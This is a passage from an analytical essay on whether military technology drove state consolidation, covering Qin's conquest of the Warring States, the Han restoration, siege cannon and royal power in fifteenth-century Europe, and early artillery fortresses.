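| 279 | Qin seizes the western half of Chu |
| 260 | Qin destroys the army of the state of Zhao at Changping |
| 257 | Qin holds about half of all the territory |
| 230–221 | Qin conquers Han, Zhao, Wei, Chu, Yan and Qi, in that order |

### New armies with shared weapons

In the early Spring and Autumn period, only nobles and townspeople normally served as soldiers. At the battle of Chengpu in 632 BCE, Jin fielded 700 chariots by the traditional account, and the fighting was brief. As wars became more frequent, rulers began to recruit peasants, who could fight on foot in hills and marshes where chariots were useless. By the third century BCE, chroniclers reported armies of hundreds of thousands. The historian Sima Qian, writing roughly a century after the unification, said that more than 400,000 Zhao men died at Changping.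 Many modern historians doubt that number, but they accept that armies had become far larger.

The crossbow suited these new armies. Its bronze trigger held the drawn string until the soldier chose to shoot, so a conscript could learn to use it much faster than an archer could master a bow. In 341 BCE crossbowmen from Qi ambushed and destroyed an army from Wei at Maling. Iron mattered less in battle than people often think. Several states made iron swords and armor, but nearly all the weapons that archaeologists have found with the First Emperor's terracotta army are bronze.

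The state of Zhao created an independent cavalry force in 307 BCE, only 86 years before the unification. Turchin and colleagues found a much longer delay, of three or four centuries, between the arrival of cavalry and the first very large empires. Zhao was also the state best known for its cavalry, yet it lost at Changping.

Defenders also had new methods. Towns had thick walls of rammed earth, and several states, including Qin, built long walls across their frontiers. Followers of the philosopher Mozi, who condemned aggressive war, wrote instructions for defending towns against ladders, ramps and tunnels. They described how to dig toward the attackers' tunnel and pump smoke into it with bellows. Sunzi's *Art of War* advises against attacking walled cities, because preparing the equipment takes three months and piling up earth against the walls takes three more.

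No known cost records show whether attack or defense gained overall, and the evidence from sieges is mixed. After Qi's defeat in 284 BCE, about seventy of its towns fell to an invading army from Yan, but two held out for five years, and the invaders then lost everything they had taken. Qin besieged Handan, Zhao's capital, after its victory at Changping but failed to take it. In 225 BCE Qin captured Wei's capital by diverting a river against the walls for three months. Qin also needed a century after its reforms to acquire half of the territory, which is slow for a period when conquest was supposedly easy.

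Hui rejects Gilpin's explanation, arguing that swords and crossbows can hardly have favored conquest if the far more powerful artillery of early modern Europe favored defense. But powerful guns may face equally powerful fortresses, which weakens her objection. A stronger objection is that there is little evidence that attack was easy, and easy attack would not explain why Qin in particular won.

By the end of its wars of conquest, Qin hardly needed better weapons. If it held half of the territory in 257 BCE, its six rivals held an average of one-twelfth each, or one-sixth as much as Qin. If revenue was roughly proportional to land, Qin could have defeated an average rival that fought alone, even if it had to spend five times as much as the defender. It is harder to explain how Qin came to hold half of the territory.

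### What Shang Yang changed

Qin copied much of its system from Wei, which had begun to replace noble administrators with appointed ones around 445 BCE. Shang Yang, an official who had worked in Wei, moved to Qin and persuaded its duke to go further. His reforms of 356 and 350 BCE connected farming, taxation and war:

1. Officials registered every household and put households into small groups whose members had to answer for each other's crimes. From the registers, the government knew whom to tax and whom to conscript.
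2. Registered men received land. They owed land tax, head tax, labor and military service in return. Hui cites one estimate that the state took nearly two-thirds of what a household produced, though nobody has analyzed the total burden systematically.
3. Soldiers earned ranks in battle. According to the *Book of Lord Shang*, a collection of texts linked to the reformer, a man who took the head of an armored enemy gained one rank, along with farmland, a house plot and a servant. Desertion or surrender could mean death.
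4. Birth stopped guaranteeing office. Nobles who achieved nothing in war lost their privileges, and the ruler appointed officials on merit.
5. Qin divided its land into counties under magistrates whom the ruler could dismiss. Below them, townships and villages extended the government's reach to each household.

The county mattered most for conquest. In a fief, a noble kept the revenue and commanded his own troops, so a ruler who rewarded a general with conquered land created a possible rival. In a county, the ruler controlled both the revenue and the troops, and a captured district could help pay for the next campaign. Chen's data include no Qin counties dated before 480 BCE, then 8 new ones by 395 BCE, 23 by 308 BCE and 39 by 222 BCE. With another 123 that are undated, Qin's counties make up almost half of those recorded for all the states.

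Qin's rivals also had conscripts, counties and appointed officials. Hui claims that Qin applied these measures more thoroughly and gained from starting late, since it could choose among methods that others had already tried. She reports that the king of Qin mobilized 600,000 men from his own population to invade Chu in the 220s BCE. If both that number and her estimate of about 20 million people in all the states are right, this army contained 3 percent of their combined population.

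### Did war create the bureaucracy?

If constant war produced Qin's institutions, weapons could still have influenced the outcome indirectly, by making war so frequent or so dangerous that states had to reorganize. In *War and Bureaucratization in Qin China*, the sociologists Kiser and Cai (2003) argued for the link between war and institutions, holding that centuries of fighting had weakened the aristocracy and supplied roads, disciplined personnel and a model of bureaucratic organization.

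Zhao objected that the worst wars came after the reforms. He counted twenty Warring States wars with more than 20,000 reported casualties, and fifteen of them took place between 317 and 256 BCE, after the main wave of reform had ended. He also thought the earlier wars had strengthened the nobles, because rulers gave them conquered land. The noble families that had overthrown the duke of Jin and divided his state appointed officials so that other nobles would not overthrow them in turn. In Zhao's account, reform made total war possible, and each state's success then forced its neighbors to reform.

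In a reply printed with Zhao's comment, Kiser and Cai argued that many small wars can wear down an aristocracy as well as a few large ones can. By their count, there was war in about 75 percent of the years from 722 to 222 BCE. Five of the six states they examined began their reforms after 405 BCE, when, by Zhao's own dating, large-scale war began. They also asked why a powerful aristocracy would abolish its own monopoly on office.

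The two accounts of the aristocracy conflict less than the exchange suggests. In Jin, fighting reduced six great families to three. The surviving families were stronger and had become rulers themselves, with fewer nobles left to oppose them. Zhao has the better case on the timing of the largest wars, and Hui's figures support him. Qin became more aggressive after its reforms. It started only 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers between 656 and 357 BCE, but 51 of the 95 between 356 and 221 BCE.

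In Chen's model, a ruler either gives a district to a noble as a fief or runs it as a county through a magistrate. The noble has more to lose than the magistrate if the district falls, so he defends it harder. The magistrate has to join even distant and unprofitable attacks, because the ruler can dismiss him. Defensive wars should therefore favor fiefs, and offensive wars should favor counties.

She tested this on 95 fiefs and counties that Jin and Chu created between 772 and 496 BCE. Border districts were 25 to 30 percentage points more likely to be fiefs than inland ones, and those next to a strong neighbor were about 40 points more likely. After a district became a county, its state made about 0.3 more attacks per decade at a distance of 51 to 150 miles, a rise of roughly a quarter. The records do not show which districts sent troops, and rulers may have put counties where they already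 planned to attack. But the pattern fits Qin, whose sheltered position in the west let it put more of its effort into offense.

### Why the other states failed to stop Qin

Six other states, together stronger than Qin for most of this period, could have combined against it. Diplomats proposed this from the 330s BCE onward, calling it *hezong*, the alliance of the weaker states. Hui found only eight allied responses to Qin's 51 wars of expansion. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three defeated Qin but did it no lasting damage.

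One reason Qin could conquer the other six states was that they wanted each other's land. Of the 95 great-power wars after 356 BCE, 27 were among these six, and Qin often invaded a state that was already fighting someone else. At first Wei and then Qi looked more threatening than Qin, and Hui judges that Qin caught up with Qi only in 288 BCE. Four years later, Qin helped turn the other states' fear of a dominant state against Qi. By the time Qin was clearly the main threat, most of the states that might have checked it were badly weakened.

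Qin also worked to keep its enemies apart, a strategy called *lianheng*. In 312 BCE its king offered Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometer) to abandon an alliance with Qi. Chu accepted, but Qin handed over only 6 *li*. The king of Chu was furious and attacked twice, but he was defeated both times and lost land. During the war of 262–257 BCE, Qin bribed officials in the state of Zhao to have an able commander dismissed, and Zhao then suffered its disastrous defeat at Changping. After a coalition under a general from Wei defeated Qin in 247 BCE, Qin again paid courtiers, this time to spread a rumor that the general wanted the throne. His king removed him, and the alliance fell apart.

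Each conquest made the next one easier. Qin first took nearby land and used it as a supply base, which reduced the loss of strength with distance that Boulding described. Its counties drew taxes and recruits from the new land. Qin also killed defeated soldiers in large numbers so that losing states could not rebuild their armies. By the 230s BCE, Han and Wei had each shrunk to the size of a single Qin prefecture. Qin then switched from gradual expansion to rapid conquest, partly to leave its remaining enemies no time to form another alliance.

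Hui thinks Qin's victory was not settled until late. She notes that in 247 BCE, when Qin already held about half of the territory, a coalition drove it back to the Yellow River. Several states might have lasted longer if the king of Wei had kept his general. That possibility counts against any theory that weapons alone determined the number of states.

In *在西方比较历史方法的阴影下* ("In the Shadow of Western Comparative-Historical Methods"), a review of her book, Zhao (2006) argues that she gives strategy too much credit, since social conditions determine which strategies can work. Shang Yang faced only a declining nobility, not the independent cities and powerful church that limited European kings. Zhao also stresses Qin's location. East of the Hangu Pass the land opens into a plain, and after taking Sichuan, Qin could send armies down the Yangtze into the heart of Chu.

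Hui denies that Qin's position was better than its rivals', but the record of Qin's defeats supports Zhao's view that it was. Qin could lose a battle on the plain, retreat behind the pass and recover, while Wei and Han had enemies on every side. Having easily defended home territory thus helped Qin attack other states. But geography does not fully explain Qin's success, since Qin had the same mountains in 419–385 BCE, when Wei repeatedly beat it and took land west of the Yellow River.

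### A model in which one state absorbs the rest

The economists Chu, Peretto and Furukawa (2023), in *Evolution from Political Fragmentation to a Unified Empire in a Malthusian Economy*, ask when competition of this kind leaves several states standing and when it leaves one. In their model, farmers also serve as soldiers. More land per farmer means more food, and more food means more surviving children. Rulers take a share of the harvest for their own consumption. The total amount of land is fixed, and in each generation the states divide it according to the rule

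state *i*'s share of the land = μᵢNᵢ^φ ÷ the sum of μⱼNⱼ^φ over all states,

where N is a state's population and μ is its military power. The exponent φ measures how strongly numbers translate into territory. If φ is 0, population makes no difference to a state's share of the land. If φ is 1, a state that doubles its population relative to a rival also doubles its land relative to that rival.

A growing state takes land, which feeds more people, who take more land. But as more people farm the same land, each produces less, which slows the expansion. When φ is below 1, this effect eventually stops the expansion, and every state survives at some size. When φ equals 1, nothing stops the leading state from expanding, and the other states shrink toward zero.

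Suppose two states are identical except that one has 20 percent more military power. The example is invented, but the shares follow from the model's equations.

| φ | Weaker state's share of the land in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 1 | 0% |

With the same advantage, a stronger state takes a little land from a weaker one in one setting and conquers it entirely in another. A weapon that every state has does not change their relative military power, so it cannot explain why Qin won, but it can raise φ. A larger population added little to a noble chariot force, because few families could supply a team and crew, whereas each registered peasant added to an army of conscripts with spears and crossbows. Mass infantry may therefore have made it more likely that one state would conquer the others, while organization, location and diplomacy determined which one.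 This explanation is consistent with the model, and Chu and colleagues mention military technology, along with geographic barriers, as a possible influence on φ, but they do not measure φ for China or anywhere else.

The mechanism is also slow. Suppose that φ is 1 and that doubling a farmer's land raises his output by about 41 percent. After ten generations, roughly the length of the Warring States period, the weaker state in the example would still have a quarter of the land. To take 99 percent in that time, the stronger state would need more than twice its rival's military power. The model also has no battles, alliances or bribes, whereas Qin won mainly by capturing districts and destroying armies.

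Its account of Qin has other weak points. In the model, the state whose rulers take the least for themselves should win, other things being equal, but Qin's taxes were probably very high. Taxes there pay only for the rulers' consumption, while Qin's also paid for soldiers, roads and granaries. Chu and colleagues credit Qin's irrigation works with raising its farm output, but they date the two main projects to 256 and 246 BCE, when Qin already held about half of the territory. Empires in the model can't break up once they form, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out natural disasters, civil war and the decay of institutions.

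### The fall of Qin and the Han restoration

Qin's empire broke up within fifteen years of its founding in 221 BCE. The First Emperor extended Qin's system of counties to the whole country and standardized its script, measures and coinage. He also confiscated weapons from the conquered population and, according to Sima Qian, melted them down into bells and twelve giant statues. This left the center with nearly all the arms, which should have made the empire easier to hold if control depended on weapons.

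But the emperor kept expanding his empire. He sent armies against the steppe nomads in the north and into the far south, and he conscripted huge numbers of laborers to build walls, roads and his own tomb. Hui argues that the burdens of this expansion soon outweighed its benefits, and that heavy taxes and forced labor left people with little to lose by rebelling. Qin's system of rewarding soldiers with rank and land won from enemies may have added to the strain, because no rich neighboring states were left to conquer.

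The First Emperor died in 210 BCE. The next year, a group of conscripts rebelled more than 700 kilometers east of the capital, at first with few proper weapons, while many of Qin's best troops were on distant frontiers. Other risings followed, and rebels soon revived all six kingdoms Qin had destroyed. Qin's last ruler surrendered in 206 BCE. The revival of the kingdoms is hard to reconcile with Zhao's argument that, before modern nationalism, ordinary people cared little who ruled them and would not organize lasting resistance after their rulers fell. People were at least still willing to fight under the old kingdoms' names.

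Liu Bang, a former minor official of Qin, defeated the other rebel leaders by 202 BCE and founded the Han dynasty. He kept Qin's system of counties in the west but gave more than half of the empire, mostly in the east, to kings who ran their own governments. The first kings were his allies, and later most were his relatives. This arrangement made distant provinces easier to hold but left them able to rebel. In 154 BCE seven of the kingdoms did so. The emperor's armies defeated them within months, and the court then took over the appointment of the kingdoms' senior officials. The emperor's soldiers carried much the same spears, swords and crossbows as the Qin troops who had failed to hold the empire half a century earlier.

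## Did cannon end the independence of small lordships in Europe?

Medieval kings in western Europe had much the same problem as the early Han emperors. They had granted land to nobles in return for service, and the nobles could retreat behind their own walls. By about 1500, cannon that could break castle walls had appeared, and far fewer lords in France or Spain could defy the crown from a castle. Rogers (1993), in *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years’ War*, defends the idea that the two changes were connected and traces it to Adam Smith and David Hume.

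### How a castle protected a minor lord

Before cannon, builders made walls high to keep out ladders and missiles, and fairly thin because extra stone was more useful for adding height than thickness. A small garrison with enough food could wait behind such a wall until the besiegers ran out of supplies or money. Feudal armies struggled to sustain long sieges because vassals normally owed about forty days of service a year, according to Spruyt (2007), in *War, Trade, and State Formation*. A king who wanted to surround a castle for a year therefore needed nine contingents in succession, or had to pay men to stay.

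The French lawyer Pierre Dubois complained in the early fourteenth century that an army could hardly take a castle within a year, and that the siege cost more than the castle was worth. The stronger side therefore often accepted a poor settlement. A lord could keep his position without defeating his king, as long as removing him would cost the king too much.

Town walls had the same effect. In *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation*, Mangini and Petroff (2022) point out that a town generally needed the local lord's permission to build a wall, because a walled town could revolt more easily. Sieges of walled cities usually failed, and most of the cities that fell in this period fell to rebels inside them.

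### A century of weak guns

Europeans used cannon for about a hundred years before cannon broke many walls. When the English besieged Berwick in 1333, they fired their guns into the town and knocked down houses, but the defenders held out until their food ran short. In 1353 a small gun cost 13 shillings and 4 pence, a fifth of the price of a springald, an older engine that shot large bolts. Towns and minor lords could afford such guns, and garrisons used them against besiegers, so early cannon gave kings little advantage.

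Rogers dates the important improvements to between 1400 and 1430. In 1400 the barrel of a large gun was only 1 to 1.5 times as long as the ball was wide. By 1430 it was at least three times the ball's width, so the expanding gas pushed the ball for longer and the ball left the gun faster. Because a ball's energy grows with the square of its speed, a ball traveling 40 percent faster hits with about twice the energy. Longer barrels also saved time, because gunners could skip sealing the ball in place with wet mud and straw, which had to dry before each shot. Firing had been so slow that when one gunner managed three shots in a day, each at a different target, people thought the devil had helped him and he had to make a pilgrimage to Rome.

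Gunsmiths learned to build these barrels from long iron staves bound with white-hot hoops that tightened as they cooled. Ironworkers began adding limestone to the furnace, which extracted more iron from the same ore, and the price of cannon fell by about a third. Powder makers also began mixing the ingredients wet and drying them into grains, a process called corning. Corned powder burned faster than sifted powder, and its ingredients did not separate during transport. Some gunners claimed that it was three times as powerful.

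Between the 1450s and the 1470s, gunfounders and armies also adopted two-wheeled carriages, pivots on the sides of the barrel for aiming, and iron balls in place of stone. Because iron is much denser than stone, a smaller gun could do the same damage and keep up with an army. The giant Pumhart von Steyr of about 1420, by contrast, fired a stone ball weighing more than 1,500 pounds.

Historians disagree about which improvement in cannon mattered most. Blum and Dudley (1989), in *A Spatial Approach to Structural Change*, attribute the recovery of Charles VII of France between 1435 and 1445 to a new projectile, the iron ball. They think neither professional soldiers nor growing trade can explain the recovery. Rogers thinks iron balls were generally adopted later, and he gives more weight to barrels and powder. He supports his dating with the length of sieges in northern and western France.

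| Place | Date | How long it held out | What chroniclers blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rouen | 1418–19 | Nearly 6 months | Hunger |
| Cherbourg | 1418 | 7 months | Hunger |
| Meaux | 1421 | 7 months | Hunger |
| Guise | 1424–25 | About 13 months | Hunger |
| Harfleur | 1449 | 17 days | Bombardment |
| Bayeux | 1450 | 16 days | Bombardment |
| Blaye | 1451 | 5 days | Bombardment |

These sieges were not chosen at random, and the attackers changed as well as the guns. The English carried out the first four, and the French, who had much better artillery by then, carried out the last three. Harfleur is the closest comparison, because it had resisted an English siege for more than three months as recently as 1440. The change was also gradual. A few towns surrendered to bombardment in 1423, but the castle of Torcy held out for six months in 1429.

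### Did guns win the wars?

Charles VII retook Normandy from the English in about a year, in 1449–50. A contemporary English document lists a hundred strongpoints that his army captured. If each had taken sixteen days, a single siege train would have needed more than four years to batter them all. Many garrisons must have surrendered before the guns had done much damage, and Ayton and Price say in *The Military Revolution from a Medieval Perspective* that the threat of bombardment could be enough. Guns explain the speed of the reconquest better than the victory itself, because the French had other advantages. The people of Rouen rose against the English garrison, and in April 1450 a French army destroyed the English relief force at Formigny.

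The case for guns is stronger in Guienne, in the southwest. Its people sympathized with the English, yet the region fell quickly in 1451 because cannon opened the towns. Conquest did not make the townspeople loyal, and the next year Bordeaux let an English army back in. Charles had to win the battle of Castillon in 1453 to recover the city.

At Constantinople in 1453, the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II used a huge bombard designed by the Hungarian gunmaker Orban. According to one chronicler, Orban had first offered to work for the Byzantine emperor, who could not afford him. The guns broke the land walls in several places, but the defenders filled the gaps with earth and timber, and the city held out for more than seven weeks. It fell to a mass assault by an army perhaps ten times as large as the garrison. Mehmed probably could not have stormed the walls without guns. But his predecessors had already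 taken nearly all of the empire's land. By 1453 it consisted of little more than the capital and part of southern Greece, and for decades it had been too small to defend itself without the walls.

The Muslim kingdom of Granada, in the mountains of southern Spain, had survived beside larger Christian neighbors for more than two centuries. Ferdinand of Aragon and Isabella of Castile conquered it between 1482 and 1492 with about 180 siege guns. Ronda, built on a cliff, surrendered after about two weeks in 1485. Larger places held out longer, Málaga for more than three months in 1487 and Baza for about six in 1489, and Málaga surrendered in large part because of hunger. The city of Granada negotiated its surrender after a long blockade. During the war, members of the kingdom's ruling family also fought each other for the throne. The guns let Ferdinand and Isabella take the kingdom one fortress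 at a time, but the two monarchs could concentrate on Granada partly because their marriage had ended the rivalry between Castile and Aragon.

When Charles VIII of France invaded Italy in 1494, his artillery reportedly did in hours what took Italian guns days. The Florentine historian Guicciardini wrote that rulers had once been almost impossible to dislodge, but now lost their states if they lost the open country. Charles entered Naples in February 1495 after few serious sieges, because Florence's ruler had handed over his fortresses and the king of Naples had abdicated. Within weeks, several Italian states joined a league against Charles. He marched home that summer, and the troops he left behind soon lost Naples. His guns, and the fear of them, had made it easy to take territory but did not help him keep it against a coalition.

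Cannon also did not protect everyone who owned them. In the 1430s the dukes of Burgundy had some of the best siege artillery in Europe. But in 1477 Duke Charles the Bold died fighting an army with many Swiss foot soldiers. He left a daughter but no son, and the French king seized the duchy. Brittany came to the French crown after a military defeat followed by royal marriages.

### Bean's argument about the cost of independence

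In a passage that Blum and Dudley quote, Bean credits two military changes with strengthening kings against their barons. Professional infantry became important again, and then, around 1450, cannon suddenly became able to destroy castles. He considers cannon the larger change.

Bean argues that the smallest territory a lord needed to stay independent grew from a castle and its villages to one that could support a field army. While castles could withstand attack, a lord needed a wall, a well and a few dozen men, and the rents from some villages could pay for them. Once paid foot soldiers could beat knights in the field, he needed many more men than his tenants could supply. Once cannon could break his wall, he needed an army of his own or a powerful protector.

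A king could also use the same siege guns against one castle after another, while each lord had to strengthen his own walls. In principle the lords could have pooled their money, but Mangini and Petroff argue that such alliances suffered from free-riding, since places in the interior gained from strong border defenses whether or not they helped pay for them. The Hanseatic League, an association of trading cities, won Danish territory in the fourteenth century but gave it up because its members could not agree on who should pay to hold it.

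Bean supported his case with figures for royal revenue and the size of armies. After adjusting for prices, English kings may have raised three or four times as much per head as French kings in the High Middle Ages. At the start of the sixteenth century they raised only about a third more. For Spain, he cites an increase in the royal treasury's revenue from 800,000 maravedis in 1470 to 22 million in 1504. This rise of more than 27 times is too large for cannon to explain. In 1470 the crown had lost control of much of its income, and Isabella later took back revenues that nobles had acquired.

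Bean estimated the size of medieval field armies, but he acknowledged that nobody knows how many men the barons and the king left behind in garrisons. Some of the later growth in royal armies may therefore have been soldiers moving from a baron's service to the king's.

Rogers describes a cycle in which cannon gave a king control of more land, which brought in more tax revenue, which paid for more cannon and soldiers. He cites an estimate that central governments in Western Europe doubled their inflation-adjusted tax revenue per head between 1450 and 1500. The cycle could explain that increase, but so could an economic recovery or better tax collection.

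*The Concept of "Military Economies of Scale"* disputes that larger armies had any special advantage at this date. It defines military economies of scale as cases where adding a given percentage to an army's men and equipment raises its destructive power by a larger percentage. Ancient and medieval armies had no such economies in combat because only the front ranks could fight. Once every soldier could fire at every enemy, an army's power grew with the square of its size, so doubling an army made it four times as powerful. The article finds this advantage in all modern armies by 1700, which is too late for Bean's dates. But its definition concerns combat, and a king could still save money by using one siege train against many castles.

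### Infantry could help commoners as well as kings

Rogers thinks two revolutions took place during the Hundred Years' War of 1337–1453. In the first, foot soldiers with pikes, halberds and longbows learned to defeat armored cavalry. Flemish townsmen beat French knights at Courtrai in 1302, though swampy ground helped them. The Swiss won on open ground at Laupen in 1339, and English archers and dismounted knights won at Crécy in 1346. The second revolution was the rise of artillery that could break down walls.

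The infantry revolution greatly reduced the cost of a useful soldier. A knight's horses, armor and weapons cost about £32 in the mid-thirteenth century, more than ten years' wages for a foot archer. In the early fifteenth century, a crossbowman could equip himself for about a fortieth of what the knight's equipment had cost. The county of Flanders fielded a larger army at Courtrai than the kingdom of France.

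Bean expected infantry to strengthen kings, but Rogers links infantry to the growing power of commoners. After Courtrai, the Flemish guilds gained political power and control of their own finances. In England, the House of Commons became as important as the Lords around the time archers became as important as knights. Rebels with longbows forced the English government to abandon its poll tax in 1381. Charles VI of France dropped a plan to train all his subjects with the bow after realizing that the archers together would be stronger than his princes and nobles.

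The two accounts are compatible if the effect of infantry depended on who paid the soldiers. Men who owned their weapons and served with their neighbors could defend a canton or a town against a prince, as the Swiss did. Hired soldiers served the king who paid them, so infantry would have raised the minimum size a state needed to survive only where rulers could afford to hire it for long periods.

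### Guns and permanent armies were separate costs

In 1442 the French government spent more than twice as much on artillery as on bows, arrows, lances and similar equipment. That comparison excludes wages, which Ayton and Price say were by far the largest cost of war in the early modern period. A gun could last for years once bought, but soldiers needed food and pay for as long as they served. Charles VII founded permanent cavalry companies in 1445, and by 1478 France could maintain a standing army of about 25,000 men, according to McNeill, quoted by Blum and Dudley. Spain supported an estimated 200,000 men in the 1590s. France supposedly employed 400,000 a century later, though Ayton and Price doubt that number.

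Siege guns made attack easier, whereas permanent armies made war more expensive for both attackers and defenders. A small polity could therefore be at a disadvantage even when defense was strong, because it could not pay its soldiers for as long as a large neighbor could. Large states also struggled to pay for war. Spain suspended payments on its debts in 1575, 1596, 1607, 1627, 1647 and 1653, and its demands for money helped provoke the Catalan revolt of 1640.

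Historians often combine these changes under the name *military revolution*, the disputed thesis that early modern changes in guns, fortresses and armies transformed European states. Michael Roberts proposed it in a lecture in 1955, arguing that firepower, larger armies and more ambitious strategy had changed European politics between 1560 and 1660. Geoffrey Parker later gave more weight to sieges, navies and the sixteenth century. Jeremy Black countered that the major changes came either in the Middle Ages or after 1660. In his latest version of the thesis, Parker (2022), in *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?*, separates four developments on land:

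| Decade | Development |
|---|---|
| 1430s | Guns that could smash walls |
| 1520s | Fortresses that could withstand those guns |
| 1540s | Larger field armies |
| 1590s | Volley fire by musketeers, with field artillery in support |

On this chronology, siege guns had a clear advantage for only about ninety years. Field armies began to grow after that advantage had ended, so easy sieges cannot have directly caused their growth.

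### Royal taxes came before the guns

Some medievalists object that strong monarchies were already forming while castles were still hard to take. Spruyt attributes this argument to historians associated with Joseph Strayer, who pointed to Norman administration and the French crown's successes in the thirteenth century. By Bean's own estimate, English kings once raised several times as much per head as French kings, which also shows that a crown could tax heavily without modern artillery.

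The English captured King Jean II of France in 1356 and set his ransom at 3 million crowns, about twenty years of the English crown's ordinary revenue. The French government introduced regular taxes to pay it, decades before cannon could bring down a castle. Charles VII inherited this experience of national taxation and made his own direct tax effectively permanent around 1439. He could buy Europe's best siege train because he already had the money and officials a minor lord lacked.

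Spruyt adds that if kings had won simply by selling the most efficient protection, many warlords would have replaced them. Few did, and royal families lasted a long time. He also describes rival explanations in which growing trade gave towns a reason to support kings who standardized coinage, weights and laws. These arguments don't show that cannon were unimportant, since a king with taxes but no effective siege guns still had to wait outside each castle, as the English did at Rouen and Guise.

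### When expensive war weakens a state

Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, ask why frequent war strengthened some states and not others. In their model, a local power holder keeps each district's taxes until the ruler takes over collection. The ruler must buy off or crush each power holder, and he starts with those who resist least, so each further district costs more to take over. These costs are higher in countries with deep ethnic divisions or strong regional elites.

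Two such rulers may then go to war. Each spends his revenue on the fighting, and the winner takes the later revenue of both countries. If the armies are the same size, ruler H's chance of defeating ruler F is

R_H^λ ÷ (R_H^λ + R_F^λ),

where R is a ruler's revenue and λ measures how much money affects victory. A ruler with twice his rival's revenue wins half the time if λ is 0, two-thirds of the time if λ is 1, and eight times out of nine if λ is 3.

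When money matters little, war discourages rulers from building a tax system, because a poorer neighbor has a good chance of seizing the proceeds. If λ is 1 and two identical rulers are certain to fight, each raises only half the revenue he would raise in peace. As money becomes more important, the ruler of the more united country starts to gain from centralizing, while his divided rival still invests less than in peacetime. If the divided country also fights much less effectively, its revenue can fall as money becomes more important. In this model, therefore, war strengthens states only under certain conditions. This qualifies the *bellicist theory*, the view that preparing for and fighting wars was the main cause of the modern state.

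Gennaioli and Voth compared the model with 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650 the richer side won less than half the time, and a bigger advantage in revenue did not help. After 1650 the richer side won more often, and its chances rose with the size of its advantage. The evidence for a change is weaker in the full regressions. The estimated effect of revenue is 0.45 before 1650, based on only 38 battles, and 0.62 afterward, based on 215, a difference well within the margin of error.

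Gennaioli and Voth also measured taxes per head in days of urban wages. Between 1500 and 1780, taxes rose from 1.5 to 15.5 days in England and fell from 1.7 to 1.5 in the Ottoman Empire. Before 1650, this tax burden never fell over a fifty-year period in the less divided states, while it fell in 12.5 percent of such periods in the more divided states. After 1650, it fell in 12.5 percent of periods in the less divided states and 33 percent in the more divided ones. Taxes were higher in both groups when money mattered more in battle, but the association was about two and a half times as strong in the less divided states. These comparisons rest on 53 observations, and Gennaioli and Voth present them as correlations that fit their theory, without claiming to have identified a cause.

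Their results provide little evidence about the lords who lost their castles in the fifteenth century, because the battles in the sample begin in 1500, the states were mostly large, and money became a clear advantage only two centuries after guns had begun to break walls. The results fit an explanation based on the cost of permanent armies and navies much better than one based on the arrival of siege cannon.

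Polish nobles kept much of the independence that French lords had lost, long after cannon had become common. Their assembly required unanimity, which repeatedly blocked reform. Poland's revenue was half of England's in 1500 and about 5 percent of England's in 1780. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the whole country among themselves.

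## Did the new artillery fortresses protect small states?

By the 1520s, Italian engineers had designed a fortress that could withstand siege cannon. Other Europeans had been slow to see the need for one. In *Learning When to Fight*, Tchaouchev (2025) argues that reports from Constantinople in 1453 convinced many of them that guns could break good walls, and suggests that this led rulers to spend more on fortification. The new *artillery fortress* made sieges slow again. Slow sieges had protected minor lords before cannon, so the fortress might have protected small states too, but it cost far more than the walls it replaced.

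### How the fortress worked

Unlike medieval walls, the new ones were low and very thick, and they stood in a deep ditch, so gunners outside could see little more than the top. Builders packed earth behind a facing of brick or stone, because earth absorbs the impact of a cannonball that would shatter stone.

Low walls are easier to storm, so the defenders had to be able to shoot at every part of the ditch. A round tower leaves a patch of ground directly in front of it that men on the neighboring walls cannot hit, and attackers who reached it could dig or plant explosives in safety. Engineers therefore replaced towers with bastions, which are projections shaped like arrowheads. The outer faces of each bastion follow the lines of fire from its neighbors, which removes the blind spot. Cannon in the sides of the bastion, near where it joins the wall, fired along the ditch. Smaller fortifications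 beyond the ditch kept the enemy's guns farther away.

An attacker could still dig trenches toward the ditch, drag guns forward, break down a section of wall and assault the gap, but he had to do it under fire from several directions. Many commanders preferred to surround the town and starve it out. They dug one line of trenches facing the town and a second facing outward, against any army that came to relieve it. When the Dutch besieged the Spanish-held town of 's-Hertogenbosch in 1629, they used about 25,000 men and a ring of some 40 kilometers, according to figures in *Was there a Military Revolution in Sixteenth- and Seventeenth-Century Europe*. Even if every man had been on duty at once, spread evenly along the ring, there would have been only one every 1.6 meters.

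Commanders often thought tunneling under walls worked better than bombarding them, and many tried an assault or a surprise attack to save time (Parrott and Ágoston 2025, *Introduction to volume III*, *Cambridge History of War*).

The full design was so expensive, and required so much demolition inside a town, that communities argued about whether to build it. Pope Paul III planned eighteen bastions around Rome but gave up in 1542, reportedly after learning that one had cost 44,000 ducats. Many towns reinforced their medieval walls instead. At Metz in 1552, the French garrison piled earth behind the old walls and held off a much larger army under Emperor Charles V. Charles lifted the siege around the new year, after cold and disease had ruined his troops.

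Many historians call the artillery fortress the *trace italienne*. Parker, who popularized the term, now considers it his own error and wants historians to drop it. He had used it since 1972, believing that people in the sixteenth century did too. In 2014 the Belgian scholar Philippe Bragard reported that he could not find any early modern examples. Parker searched for his original source, and the closest he found was a French manual of 1674 that taught young noblemen to draw fortifications in the Italian style.

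### An obstacle to empire

Charles V came closer than any other ruler of his century to dominating Europe. He inherited Spain, the Netherlands, southern Italy and Austria, and the German princes elected him emperor in 1519. Some historians credit the artillery fortress with stopping him and his Spanish successors from going further. Cannon had let Charles VII of France retake Normandy in about a year, but against the new fortresses a king might need most of a year to take one town. He could run out of money long before he finished his conquest, and the long sieges gave his rivals time to recover and find allies.

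Other historians give more weight to politics. In Rogers's 1995 collection of essays on the military revolution, Simon Adams asked whether tactics or politics decided the fate of Habsburg hegemony. Charles often had to fight France, the Ottomans and German Protestant princes in quick succession, and he would have been short of money even if every town had been easy to take.

The Dutch Revolt is the best evidence that the new fortresses protected small states. Provinces in the Netherlands rebelled against Charles's son, Philip II of Spain, and the war lasted from 1568 to 1648, with one long truce. Spain had perhaps the best army in Europe, yet the seven northern provinces won their independence. Spanish commanders had to take towns one at a time, because the garrison of any town they bypassed could cut their supply lines. Ostend, which the Dutch could resupply by sea, held out for more than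 three years before it fell in 1604. By then the Dutch had captured the nearby port of Sluis, so Spain had gained little.

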